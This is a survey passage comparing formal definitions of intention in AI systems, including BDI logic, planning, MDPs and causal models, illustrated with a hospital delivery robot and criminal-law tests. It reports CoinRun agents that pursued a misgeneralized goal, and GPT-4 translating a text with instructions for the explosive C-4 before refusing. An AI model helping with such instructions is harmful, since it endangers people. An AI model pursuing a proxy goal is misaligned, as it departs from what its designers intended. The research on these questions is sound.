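Because nobody can read a trained system's causal model directly, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition that mentions neither beliefs nor utilities. An observer fixes one or more outcomes in the real environment at the values they had before, then checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and fixing no smaller set of outcomes would have made it do so, the agent behaviourally intended those outcomes.

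The two definitions provably agree under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility after every intervention. It must also switch from its original policy to the alternative when the two are tied. Guaranteeing an outcome that the original policy was going to produce anyway leaves that policy's value unchanged. So if an optimal agent switches, the alternative must have become at least as good, which is the condition in the first definition. Conversely, if the alternative has become at least as good, an agent that meets both assumptions will switch.

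The delivery robot passes this test. It stops opening the door if someone props it open, and it stays where it is if a porter takes over its deliveries. The robot still goes if the bucket is already on its side.

The behavioural test can give the wrong answer when an agent does not act optimally. For example, a robot might have a safety rule that makes it turn back whenever it sees water on the floor. If someone knocks the bucket over in advance, the robot abandons the trip, so it counts as having intended the spill under the behavioural definition. But it turned back because of the safety rule, which has nothing to do with why it usually makes the trip. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition can ascribe intentions to any system that adapts, and think it is more appropriate the closer the system is to a rational agent. The definition also requires the observer and the agent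 to have the same model of the environment.

### The coin at the end of the level

One of their demonstrations reinterprets an older experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere in it.

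Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent with less varied training did not intend to get the coin, because it kept the same policy when the coin was right in front of it. They conclude that the agent with more varied training did intend to get the coin, because in the same situation it stopped heading for the end of the level. They concede that checking every minimal set is infeasible, and that the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

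The conclusion is probably right, but moving a coin does not guarantee that the agent gets it. A guarantee would award the coin whatever the agent did, as when a porter takes over the delivery. Moving the coin is more like moving the ward, because the agent still has to go and get it, and the test is whether it changes its route to do so. A coin in the agent's path is also a weak test, because an agent that ignores coins will run into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

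Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined the internal state of such an agent and found signs that it doesn't represent the coin. This finding supports Ward and colleagues' conclusion more directly than the agent's route does, since an agent can hardly intend to get something it doesn't represent. It is also a problem for the behavioural method, which assumes that the observer and the agent represent the same variables.

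Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to a real guarantee. They rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained them in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. An agent that wanted keys only as a means would stop collecting them once it had enough to open every chest. These agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys earned them nothing. By the logic of the causal definition, opening chests doesn't explain the extra collecting, and the agents seem to have treated keys as an end.

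### An ambulance, a banana and an explosive

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural definition on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They treated the prompt as the environment and counted a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. The paper prints one exchange for each version of a prompt, so the exchanges are illustrations rather than measurements.

In the first example, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

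In the second, the instructions gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once. Asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It kept steering the conversation towards bananas if the user mentioned an apple, but if the user had already mentioned a banana, it just agreed that this was a good choice. In another version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, then turned to bananas, which is consistent with treating "monkey" as a means of getting the user to say "banana".

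The banana case is easier to interpret than the ambulance case because the experimenters supplied the goal. The apple is a control, which shows that GPT-4 wasn't reacting to just any fruit. In the ambulance case, the extra sentence guarantees that help is coming, but it also changes the medical situation. A reference book with separate entries for "before calling" and "after calling" would contain the same two answers.

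The last case, in which a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text into English, went wrong. The text contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translated it. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, since it stopped helping once the user claimed to have that knowledge.

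Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it. Its first translation would then resemble the nephew's car crash in Chisholm's example, and the user's learning the recipe would be unintentional. Alternatively, they suggest, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In that case, the result may have been intentional.

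On either reading, the refusal is weak evidence of intention. The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named an explosive. An experimenter could separate these effects by naming C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the refusal would have nothing to do with whether the user already had the knowledge. The example of the robot with the wet-floor rule had the same problem. An intervention is supposed to fix one fact and leave everything else alone, which a sentence in a prompt can rarely do.

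### Later uses, and more than one decision

According to Cano Córdoba, a textbook by Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown calls the search for a formal definition of intention "the road to hell", and agreeing on one was still an open problem in 2025. Researchers have nevertheless used Ward and colleagues' definition. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) turned it into benchmarks for language models. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies it to the design of a system, so that an outcome counts as intended if the designers chose the system's architecture in order to cause it. This changes the definition substantially, because the original concerns the agent's reasons for its own choice, and a designer's reasons can differ from the agent's, as they did with the CoinRun agents.

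Ward and colleagues define intention only for a single decision and leave the general case to future work. That decision can be the choice of a whole policy, which makes the restriction less severe. They argue that this even captures commitment, since choosing a policy settles what the agent will do later. But the choice settles very little if the agent can choose again later, and a model with a single decision doesn't show how the agent's reasons change as it acts. For example, once the delivery robot is standing at the open door, it only has to decide whether to go through. The state of the door now comes before the decision in the graph, so by the path criterion the robot can no longer intend it. The robot can still intend the delivery, which comes after the decision.

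*MONA* (2025) analyzes instrumental control incentives step by step in this way. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that trains each action only on its immediate reward and an approval score. When an ordinary agent acts, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward. An agent trained by the other method has an incentive to control only the next state and the two rewards that depend directly on it. If the delivery robot were trained this way, it might open the door because an overseer approves of open doors, and it would then still open the door if the delivery were guaranteed.

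Having several agents complicates the definition further, because guaranteeing an outcome can change how agents who know about the guarantee act. If the nurses learn that the door will be open, they may move the bucket. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory of interventions so that each agent can know about some interventions and not others before choosing how to act. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) shows how to turn a causal model into a game in which agents' moves are interventions on their own variables. Both papers deal with causation and strategy rather than intention, so extending the definition of intention to groups would still require deciding which agents know about the guarantee when they choose their alternatives.

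## Which features of intention does each formalism leave out?

The four formalisms disagree about what the delivery robot intends when it opens the door and goes.

| Formalism | Deliver the parcel | Open the door | Knock over the bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI logic, built from a decision tree | no | yes | yes |
| Classical planning, deletion test | yes, as the end | yes, as a means | no |
| MDP, intention quotient | yes | yes | yes |
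| Causal model, Ward and colleagues' definition | yes, if it succeeds | yes, if the delivery succeeds | no |

The formalisms give different answers about the parcel because they treat the one-in-ten chance of failure differently. Under the BDI logic, the robot cannot intend to deliver the parcel because one of its intention worlds contains no delivery. Classical planning leaves out the possibility of failure. The intention quotient does not count failures that no policy could prevent, and the causal definition requires only that the prospect of a delivery expl ​ains the robot's choice.

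The methods divide differently on the spill. The BDI and MDP verdicts depend on what accompanies the chosen course of action, and the spill always does. Classical planning and causal models use counterfactuals, which can separate outcomes that always occur together.

The causal definitions and classical planning can also disagree. If a student studies to get good grades and the job they lead to, the student does not intend the job under the causal definitions, but the job counts as an end in a planning model whose goal includes both.

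### Seven requirements from criminal law

Criminal law offers a more detailed standard than common sense. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, drew twelve requirements for a definition of intent from English and American law, and cut them to seven the following year. Ward and colleagues assess their own definition against the seven and claim that it meets all but the one on side effects. Their definition gets lower marks in the table below, where the BDI column refers to Rao and Georgeff's logic.

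| Requirement | BDI logic | Classical planning | Intention quotient | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent foresaw that it could cause the result | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The result need not have been likely | depends on the model | no | no | yes |
| The agent's own view of causes and chances decides | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | yes | yes | yes | partly |
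| Whoever intends an end intends the necessary means | no | yes | no | depends on the alternatives |
| Almost certain side effects can be obliquely intended | no | no | no | no |
| Intending a future result takes a commitment to act | yes | no | no | only if the policy is fixed |

The second requirement comes from the case of an assassin who shoots from so far away that a hit is very unlikely, but hits. If the poor odds excused him, anyone could attempt a long shot with impunity. A classical plan has to guarantee its goal, so it cannot represent the case. The intention quotient can represent it but does not classify the killing as intentional. Suppose the chance of a hit is 0.05 from a distant hill and 0.9 at close range. The quotient is 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.06, which counts as evidence that the killing was not intentional. If the assassin could not have got any closer, the quotient is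 1, but the scope of agency is only 0.05, too small for a verdict. The causal definition correctly classifies the killing as intentional, because he would have had no reason to shoot if the victim was going to die anyway.

Ashton cites an English defendant who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official, because that was his chosen means of exposing corruption. Rao and Georgeff's logic does not guarantee that an agent intends the means to its ends. It allows an intention world in which the parcel arrives and the door stays shut, just as it allows one in which the parcel arrives and the bucket stays upright. The robot can therefore intend the delivery and believe that it has to open the door, yet not intend to open it. BDI programs do better, because they turn the steps of an adopted plan into goals.

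The quotient can also fail to identify a means. Suppose the ward accepts parcels half the time, a notice in the corridor shows whether it is accepting them, and the robot opens the door only when it is. Before the robot reads the notice, its quotient for delivery is 1, because no policy could deliver the parcel more often. Its quotient for opening the door is only 0.5, because it could open the door every time.

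Under the causal definitions, whether a means counts as intended depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, the owner of a plane can either blow it up for the insurance, worth 100, or go shopping, worth 1. If the payout were certain anyway, the owner would go shopping, so the payout alone explains the choice to blow up the plane, and the explosion does not count as intended even though it is the means. The paper lists the explosion as intended, but notes in a footnote that the definition might pick out only the payout. Similarly, the delivery robot intends to open the door only because going without opening it is one of its options. If staying put were the only alternative, guaranteeing an open door would not change the robot's choice.

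### Commitment and reconsideration

Ward and colleagues argue that choosing a policy captures commitment, and this fits Ashton's use of the word. For Ashton, an agent has *ulterior intent* if it is already committed to acting in a certain way should a certain situation arise, and would then intend the result. A fixed policy consists of such conditional commitments.

Courts have had to decide whether a conditional commitment counts as intent. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he had no intent to kill, because he threatened to kill drivers only if they refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Ashton points out that if conditional intent is enough, a system whose fixed policy includes a crime in some rare situation might count as attempting that crime from the day it is deployed.

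Bratman's "resistance to reconsideration" describes an agent that could reconsider its intentions but usually doesn't. This differs from the commitment of an agent with a fixed policy, which has no opportunity to reconsider.

The first of Cheng and colleagues' restaurant experiments shows the difference. Its 50 participants started at an equal distance from two restaurants on a 15-by-15 grid and expected a small bonus for efficiency. They knew that each step carried a 10% chance of random drift to a nearby square. In the last of ten rounds, the drift was deliberate. As soon as a participant moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the figure the opposite way, leaving it closer to the other restaurant. Thirty-five participants still went to their original choice, while an MDP agent did so in none of 50 simulated runs. No participant reported noticing anything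 different about the last round.

Random drifts in the earlier rounds sometimes left the two restaurants equally far away. Participants then kept to their original choice in 30 of 41 cases, and the MDP agent did so in 26 of 52. A further experiment with 20 participants found that people avoid keeping both options open. They came to crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and another, equally short, kept both within reach, so a reward maximiser had no reason to prefer either path.

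The MDP agent followed one policy throughout, so it was fully committed by Ward and colleagues' argument. Yet it switched restaurants whenever that was to its advantage, so choosing a policy is not enough for commitment in Bratman's sense. A single-minded BDI agent that had adopted one restaurant as its goal would behave like the 35 participants. A classical planner that looked for the shortest route to either restaurant after each drift would behave like the MDP agent.

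Perhaps some of the 35 didn't check the distances again. That would still fit Bratman's theory, in which intentions save such effort. General carelessness is less likely. When Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 new participants in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, 56% persisted in the last round, but the same people had ended up at the worse restaurant only 1.8% of the time in the first nine rounds.

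Persistence also varies between AI systems. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured the bias towards a current goal in people and several language models. Higher scores meant more persistence, and the average was 3.17 for people, 4.55 for GPT-5 and 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. GPT-5 was more persistent than people and Gemini but completed fewer goals, with an average of 36.7 against 38.6 for people and 39.0 for Gemini. To describe such differences, a formalism needs to represent how strongly an agent holds on to a goal separately from how much it values the goal.

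### Foreseen but unwanted

The owner who bombs the plane might be delighted if everyone on board survived. But he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off, and wanting only the money does not excuse him under criminal law. In England and Wales, jurors in a murder trial may infer intent if they are sure that death or serious harm was a virtual certainty and that the defendant knew it. The American Model Penal Code has a similar category, acting "knowingly".

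Ward and colleagues exclude such side effects because they set out to define direct intent. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never been just a description of inner mental states, and that courts use it to allocate blame and manage risk. If so, oblique intent is a rule about responsibility, and a theory of an agent's reasons can reasonably omit it, though anyone who uses the theory in court will have to add it.

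*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* does this for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose an agent takes action *a* and directly intends a result *Y*. It also obliquely intends a side effect *X* if either

P(X | a) > C or P(X | a, Y) > C,

where the probabilities are the agent's own and C is a threshold for near certainty. The second condition deals with unreliable bombs. If a bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if the owner gets what he wants. Neither condition mentions utilities. In the delivery example, the spill has a probability of 1 under both conditions, so the robot obliquely intends it without directly intending it.

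The formula is flawed because neither condition requires the action to affect the outcome. The sun will rise whatever the robot does, so if the model includes the sunrise, the formula implies that the robot obliquely intends it. Cohen and Levesque's logic had the same problem with goals. The paper notes the milder oddity that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. Ashton's informal definition avoids the sunrise problem by requiring the action to cause the side effect, and the formula could include the same requirement.

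Ashton's 2021 draft makes direct and oblique intent hard to distinguish in another way. It treats a result as the agent's aim if some alternative action would have been less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this condition with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head and can hardly deny aiming to harm them. But the robot would also have been less likely to spill the water if it had stayed put, so it would directly intend the spill, and few results would count as only obliquely intended. A later version drops this condition.

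The other formalisms could add oblique intent fairly easily. A BDI logic can already express that the robot believes the spill is inevitable if it makes the trip. In classical planning all effects are certain, so every side effect would count as obliquely intended. An MDP may be the most convenient, because both probabilities can be computed from the policy and the model without the rewards. The intention quotient is not a substitute, since it is 1 even for a failed delivery.

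### Mistaken beliefs

In another of Ashton's examples, the police have sold the bomber a dud, so he cannot blow up the plane, but he still intends to. Similarly, in English law, a person can be guilty of attempting the impossible under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, and a court judges the intention by the facts as the person believed them to be.

A model therefore has to keep the agent's beliefs separate from the facts. BDI logics do so directly. In classical planning, action descriptions serve as the planner's beliefs, so the deletion test works if the investigator uses the bomber's description of the bomb.

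The intention quotient also depends on whose model the investigator uses. In a correct model, no policy can blow up the plane, so the scope is 0 and the method gives no verdict, whereas the quotient is 1 in the bomber's model. Cano Córdoba's method requires the correct model, which is why it classifies a car that misreads speed-limit signs as speeding intentionally. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute an intention to an agent only if it believes that it can fulfil a desire, but they estimate this belief from how the agent's behaviour actually turns out, so they would miss a mistaken belief.

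Ward and colleagues' main definition uses the agent's own causal model and gives the right answer. In their model for the nephew who accidentally runs over his uncle, the uncle and the pedestrian are two different people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner go further and assign probabilities to whole causal models, so an agent can be unsure how the world works as well as what will happen in it. For example, a robot might assign a probability of 0.8 to a model in which the ward door opens by itself and 0.2 to one in which it doesn't.

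The behavioural definition does not work for the dud bomb. The test guarantees the actual outcome, which here is that nothing explodes. If the bomber doesn't know about the guarantee, he acts as before and the test detects no intention. If he does know, he stays at home, and the test implies that he had intended the plane *not* to explode. Requiring the observer and the agent to share a model excludes this case from the definition, but it also excludes every other case of mistaken belief.

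Relying on the agent's beliefs means that results it fails to foresee don't count as intended. A robot with no sensor for buckets never foresees a spill, so it never intends one, even obliquely, however many it causes. Ashton suggests that an algorithm could avoid intending crimes by misjudging the likely results of its actions. Courts sometimes treat a person's wilful blindness to a fact as knowledge of it. None of the four formalisms has an equivalent, because none represents why an agent lacks a belief.

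### Intending something together

Suppose a porter agrees to hold the ward's door open while the robot carries the parcel through. In the early 1990s, Cohen and Levesque extended their logic to such teams by defining a joint persistent goal. To have one, the porter and the robot must mutually believe that the parcel is not yet delivered and that both want it delivered. Mutual belief means that each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. They must also stay committed until they mutually believe that the delivery has happened, is impossible or no longer has a point.

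The last condition creates a duty to communicate. If only the porter hears that the ward has cancelled, the porter may stop trying to deliver the parcel but must then try to make the cancellation mutually believed, in practice by telling the robot before leaving.

The SharedPlans theory of Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus, published in 1996, models teamwork in terms of individual intentions and mutual beliefs. Group members mutually believe that they have a way to reach their goal, and for each part of it, some member or subgroup intends to do it. They also intend *that* the group succeed, which differs from intending *to* do something oneself. The robot intends to go through the doorway and also intends that the porter be able to hold the door, so it should keep out of the porter's way. A shared plan can be partial, with some tasks still unassigned.

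Both theories require mutual belief, which is hard to establish. If messages can get lost, the robot can't be certain that the porter received its message, the porter can't be certain that the robot received the reply, and however many replies follow, the sender of the last one can't be certain that it arrived. Still, people show some of the behaviour the theories describe. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which young children, unlike chimpanzees, tried to re-engage a partner when a joint activity was interrupted. Toddlers who had already received their own reward were also more likely to go on helping a partner if the two had been working together.

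The other three formalisms can coordinate a team, but they do not represent shared intention separately. A classical planner can produce one plan for the robot and the porter, and the deletion test will show that holding the door is a means to the delivery. But the plan would be the same if the porter were holding the door for somebody else.

In an MDP, the result depends on whose policy the investigator varies. Suppose two robots must push together to clear a bed from a fire exit, and neither pushes. If the investigator varies one robot's policy and keeps the other's fixed, that robot can't change the outcome, so its scope is 0 and there is no verdict for either robot. If the investigator varies both policies together, the scope and the quotient for leaving the exit blocked are both 1. The robots then seem to have left the exit blocked on purpose as a pair, but not individually.

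Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that a causal model can include an action variable for each agent. One could then say that each team member intends the delivery if that member would stop once someone else guaranteed it, but this condition doesn't require a shared plan. Two strangers who call an ambulance to the same accident, each unaware of the other, also meet it.

People start to coordinate even without a common goal. In Cheng, Zhu and colleagues' second experiment, participants saw an MDP agent moving on their map and believed that a person controlled it. They knew that the two games didn't affect each other and that both players could go to the same restaurant. In the last round, 88% kept to their original choice, compared with 56% of those who had played alone and 92% of those with a real second player. Participants also chose a different restaurant from the MDP agent's in 70% of rounds,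 mainly when the agent had revealed its destination first or at the same moment, as if it now had a claim to the place. The MDP agent took no account of the participants. Theories of joint intention don't cover this behaviour either, because the players had no shared goal and had agreed on nothing.

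## Can the formalisms be translated into one another or combined?

A BDI agent and an MDP agent can face the same task, with the same states, actions and probabilities. In 2004 Simari and Parsons compared them on a test problem, and each did better on some versions of it. In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (2006), they then worked out how to turn one kind of agent into the other. They focused on the relation between policies and intentions, setting aside rewards and desires because rewards serve only to find a policy and desires only to choose an intention.

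### Plans that obey a policy

In their mapping, an intention is a state that the agent has committed to reaching. An *intention-plan*, or i-plan, is a fixed sequence of actions for reaching that state from the agent's present one. An i-plan *obeys* a policy if, in every state the agent expects to pass through, the plan's next action is the one the policy prescribes. The delivery robot's i-plan is to open the door and go through. The best policy prescribes the same two actions in the same two states, so the i-plan obeys it.

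Three propositions state that a BDI agent's i-plans obey an optimal policy:

1. If actions have certain effects and the agent can see the whole state, it must choose the intention with the highest reward and the i-plan with the highest reward.
2. If effects are uncertain, the intention and the i-plan must both have the highest expected utility.
3. If the agent can't see the whole state, the second proposition still applies once probability distributions over states take the place of states. An MDP of this kind is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP.

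The proofs are short because the assumptions nearly imply the result. An agent that always picks the best destination and the best route will take the same actions as an optimal policy, as long as both break ties in the same way.

The second proposition also needs a broader definition of a plan's value than the paper gives. Suppose the robot can take a parcel back to the stores, which is worth 6 for certain. Or it can walk to a junction where the door to one of two wards, chosen at random, will open, and a delivery there is worth 10. The best policy is to walk to the junction and enter whichever ward is open, which is worth 10. An i-plan that goes to the junction has to specify the ward in advance, so it is worth only 5 on average. The best i-plan is therefore to go back to the stores, which differs from the policy at the first step. A planner could allow for replanning at the junction, but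 it would then be calculating the value of the policy instead of the i-plan.

### Choosing an intention before costing it

A standard BDI agent deliberates before it plans. Simari and Parsons think this is why such agents struggle to behave optimally. To choose the best intention, the agent would have to know the cost and chance of success of a plan it hasn't made yet.

Suppose a second ward also wants a parcel. Delivery there is worth 12 but succeeds half the time. A robot that compares only the values of the deliveries, 12 and 10, adopts the second ward as its intention. Its planner then finds the best route, but the trip's expected value is at most 6, compared with 7.5 for the first ward.

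Boella (2002), in *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents*, had already proposed that an agent should examine the means of achieving a goal before adopting it as an intention. The planner gives each rough plan, such as "deliver to the first ward", a range of expected utility, then narrows the ranges by working out the details. If the range is 7 to 8 for the first ward and 2 to 6 for the second, the planner can drop the second without looking for a route. Because planning delays action, and delay lowers the value of every plan, the agent stops planning when it would lose more value through delay than it would gain. The partial plan it holds at that point is its intention.

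This account explains commitment by the effort that thinking takes, without treating it as a separate attitude. Bratman had denied that an intention is just the strongest desire, because an agent can have a strong desire without having settled the matter. Boella replies that the effort of planning settles it. The agent has to know roughly how fast planning narrows the ranges, which it can estimate from experience.

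### Extraction in both directions

Simari and Parsons extract an i-plan from a policy by following the policy from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely result. They stop when they reach a state with a higher value than its neighbours, and that state is the intention.

In the delivery MDP, the closed-door state is worth 7.5, the open-door state 8, and the finished state 0, because no reward remains. The search therefore stops at the open door, which becomes the robot's intention. Attaching the rewards to states instead of actions fixes this, since a completed delivery is then worth 10 − 1 = 9. But the intention is now a complete state, in which the parcel is in the ward, the door is open and the bucket is on its side, so it includes the spill as much as the delivery. The fix also fails if the trip succeeds only one time in five. The trip is still worth making, but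 going through the doorway will most likely fail, so the search stops at the open door again.

In the other direction, the conversion from an i-plan to a policy numbers the plan's actions so that the values rise towards the goal, and gives everything off the path a value of 0. Value iteration then fills in the other states, so that a robot that drifts off the path can find its way back. The robot has a usable policy from the start, and each pass of value iteration improves it. This could help with tasks that are too large to solve as MDPs but for which somebody knows a reasonable plan.

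Simari and Parsons call the numbers a reward function, but treating them as literal rewards can produce the wrong policy. Suppose opening the door earns 1, going through earns 2 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. Opening the door and going through is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the robot can also close the door, opening and closing it forever is worth about 5.3. The method works if the numbers on the path stay fixed and value iteration changes only the rest. In a further proposition, Simari and Parsons state that the resulting policy fits any given set of i-plans, but no policy can fit two plans that require different actions in the same state.

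A policy made from the agent's current plans also goes out of date when the agent changes its intention. One could instead work out and record the agent's decision for every possible state, but Simari and Parsons point out that this takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP. They describe their mappings as "of theoretical rather than practical value".

Such a table would also fail to represent the agent's commitment. Like the MDP policies in the restaurant experiment, it prescribes the same action wherever the agent was heading, unless the state includes the current intention.

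In *On Partially Observable MDPs and BDI Models*, Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons (2002) proposed using a BDI agent to specify a POMDP, because designers find beliefs and intentions more intuitive than tables of probabilities.

### Reconsideration as a decision problem

Bratman's agent has to judge whether reconsidering its intentions is worthwhile without doing most of the reconsidering. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) treats deliberation as an action with an estimated utility. Before each step, the agent compares this estimate with the utility of carrying on and does whichever has the higher utility.

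They tested the idea in Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores by reaching them. The agent carries on if its distance to the chosen hole is less than

average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes.

Suppose the average distance is 10 and about four holes have appeared since the agent last deliberated. The ratio is about 2.5, so an agent two squares from its hole keeps its plan, while one six squares away deliberates again.

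Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold one, which finished every plan before making another, and a cautious one, which replanned before every step. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored best however fast the world changed. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent while moving much less, and the cautious agent's performance fell the most.

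Surprisingly, the adaptive agent replanned sooner when planning took longer. One would expect the opposite from Bratman's argument, since time-consuming deliberation would be a reason to stick with a plan. The agent replanned sooner because the Tileworld rule leaves out the general model's penalty for time spent deliberating, and more holes have time to appear when planning is slow.

With Parsons, they also modelled the choice between deliberating and acting as a POMDP, and reported better results than existing methods. Once the POMDP is solved, the agent only has to look up whether to deliberate. But this method needs probabilities for how the world changes, and POMDPs are hard to solve. Cariani objects that detailed principles of reconsideration are either too task-specific or too computationally demanding. The rule about holes is too task-specific, and a POMDP for a realistic task could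 easily require too much computation.

### Planners inside BDI agents

The delivery robot's plan library has a plan for a closed door but none for a jammed one. If the door jams, a BDI agent with a classical planner can give the planner its current beliefs as the initial state and the delivery as the goal, and may get back a new plan that uses the service lift. Because this plan has an explicit goal, an investigator can apply the deletion test to it and separate means from side effects.

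The programmer has to do more work in return. A request to take a parcel to a ward can trigger a plan without specifying what counts as success, but the planner needs a definition of success, as well as the preconditions and effects of every action. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) uses the BDI language CAN, which has goals with a success condition and a failure condition. The agent keeps trying until one of them holds, which is close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal. Another difficulty is that a classical planner assumes nothing changes unless the plan changes it, while a BDI agent may be carrying out several intentions at once, and one of them might put the lift out of service.

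Other planners can serve the same purpose. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) uses a logic of what agents can bring about. In *A BDI Agent Architecture for a POMDP Planner*, Rens, Ferrein and van der Poel built a POMDP planner into the BDI loop to allow for unreliable actions and sensors. Their agent has several behaviours to achieve and one or more programs for each. It estimates the value of each program by looking a short way ahead, and adopts the best one for each behaviour. It then plans the adopted programs in more detail, in order of value. If one is impossible, it goes on to the next without deliberating again.

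This lets the agent evaluate an intention with little computation before adopting it. In their experiments, though, the agent looked only one step ahead when deliberating. At that depth, the delivery robot would count the penalty for opening the door but not the reward for the delivery, so the trip would look worse than staying put. On a five-by-five grid, they compared the hybrid with a simpler agent that used the same planner without explicit intentions, and called the hybrid's performance "not that impressive". They also doubted that the planner could handle realistic tasks, because the search grows very quickly with each further step.

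Later versions improved how the agent handles its goals. In *Hybrid POMDP-BDI* (Rens and Meyer, 2015), each goal has a level of desire that changes over time, and the agent can also earn rewards unrelated to its current goals. In *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (Rens and Moodley, 2016), the agent can pursue several goals at once and store plans for reuse.

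### BDI programs as MDPs

Archibald and colleagues translate CAN programs into MDPs whose states consist of the agent's beliefs, the events waiting for a response and the partly finished intentions. The MDP's actions are the choices the program leaves open, such as which plan to use and which intention to advance next. A probabilistic model checker then computes the highest and lowest probabilities of an outcome over all ways of making these choices.

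In one example, a robot has to wrap two products and move them to storage before they spoil. Wrapping and moving each fail 30% of the time with cheap packaging and 10% of the time with expensive packaging. Using expensive packaging for both products gives the best chance of storing both, 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. Using cheap packaging for one lowers this to 0.7² × 0.9² = 0.3969, and the deadlines rule out using it for both. The worst chance is 0, because a robot that divides its time badly can miss the deadlines.

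In another example, a rover has to carry out experiments at two sites. The mission can fail even though the rover's movements never do. This happens when the rover drives to the first site, switches to its other intention before doing the experiment, drives to the second site and switches back. CAN discards plans that have failed, so the rover can end up with no plan left. Each plan works by itself, but the rover isn't committed enough to finish one visit before starting the next. Model checking showed that finishing the visits one at a time succeeds with the least travelling.

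Both examples are small, and someone has to supply the failure probabilities. The best and worst chances also reflect only the behaviour the program allows, which may be less than the robot could do. If the delivery robot's program contains a single plan, the bucket falls whatever choices the model checker makes. The scope of agency for the spill is then 0, although the robot could physically stay in the corridor.

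*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a different kind of check for programs in GWENDOLEN, another BDI language. The checker examines the code the robot will actually run and can prove, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. This doesn't prove the belief will be true. Archibald and colleagues also note that earlier work with this kind of checker doesn't cover actions with chance outcomes.

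### Revising intentions under uncertainty

A model checker can show what follows from a program's rules for keeping and dropping intentions, but not whether those rules are rational. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee and colleagues, 2020) proposes such rules for actions whose outcomes are certain. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to MDPs. There, an intention is coherent with the agent's beliefs if some policy would achieve it with a probability above a threshold θ that the designer chooses.

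Their example is Theo, who has $5 and intends to go to a concert tomorrow. He believes that he has at least a 90% chance of buying a $5 ticket at the ticket office. If he stays at home, there is at most a 1% chance that a free ticket will come in the post. He then forms the intention to buy a $5 drink tomorrow. He could do both if the free ticket arrived, so the two intentions are coherent together when θ is 0, but when θ is 0.05 he has to give up the concert because they are not. He would also have to give it up if the band became famous and tickets were almost impossible to get.

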